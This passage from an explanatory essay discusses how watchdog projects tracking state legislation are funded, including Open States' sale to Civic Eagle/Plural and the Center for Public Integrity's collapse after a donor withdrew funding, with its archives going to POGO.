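Former employees kept Open States, which collects bills from every state legislature, running as an independent project. In 2021 it became part of Civic Eagle, a company that sold software for tracking legislation and later changed its name to Plural. The sale kept the free data available, but it made a public record of state bills depend on a business whose customers included people trying to influence those bills. This is not improper, and paying customers may be a steadier source of money than grants, but the owner could still reserve the most useful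 features for those who pay.

The Center for Public Integrity, which worked with *USA TODAY* and *The Arizona Republic* on the 2019 model bill investigation, lasted longer than Sunlight. CJR's *Center for Public Integrity Is Shutting Down* (2025) describes its rapid collapse. In 2023 it fell $2.5 million short of a $6 million budget goal. It explored a merger with The Markup, a technology newsroom, but The Markup joined CalMatters instead. After *The New York Times* reported in February 2024 that the centre might merge or close, a large donor, Arnold Ventures, withdrew the second half of a two-year grant worth $1 million. The centre had about 25 employees at the start of that year and none by the end of November.

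The centre had spent more than $150 million in donations over twenty years, and former staff told CJR that poor management and a weak board were also to blame for its problems. But the withdrawn grant shows how much power one donor can have over a non-profit. A donor could also use that power to discourage an investigation, although nothing suggests that this happened here.

The Center for Public Integrity closed in 2025 and dissolved in July 2026. The Project On Government Oversight, another watchdog group, took over its archives and intellectual property, according to its announcement, *Project On Government Oversight to Preserve the Center for Public Integrity's Archives*. Readers can still find the 2019 stories, but preserving them doesn't extend the search to new bills. The newspapers' count ended with bills from October 2018, and repeating it would mean collecting thousands of model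 bills again.

Public funding would be steadier, but it would give incumbents control over the budget for tools that monitor them. They could cut it after an embarrassing story, much as Congress dropped the disclosure database before anyone could use it. A university can offer more independence, as California Polytechnic State University has for Digital Democracy, but student projects tend to end when the students graduate.

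Legislatures could reduce the cost for everyone, including lobbyists, by publishing bills, votes and disclosures in a standard format that software can read. But lobbyists can already afford to clean up the records themselves, while a small newsroom may have to choose between doing that and paying a reporter to investigate what the records show.
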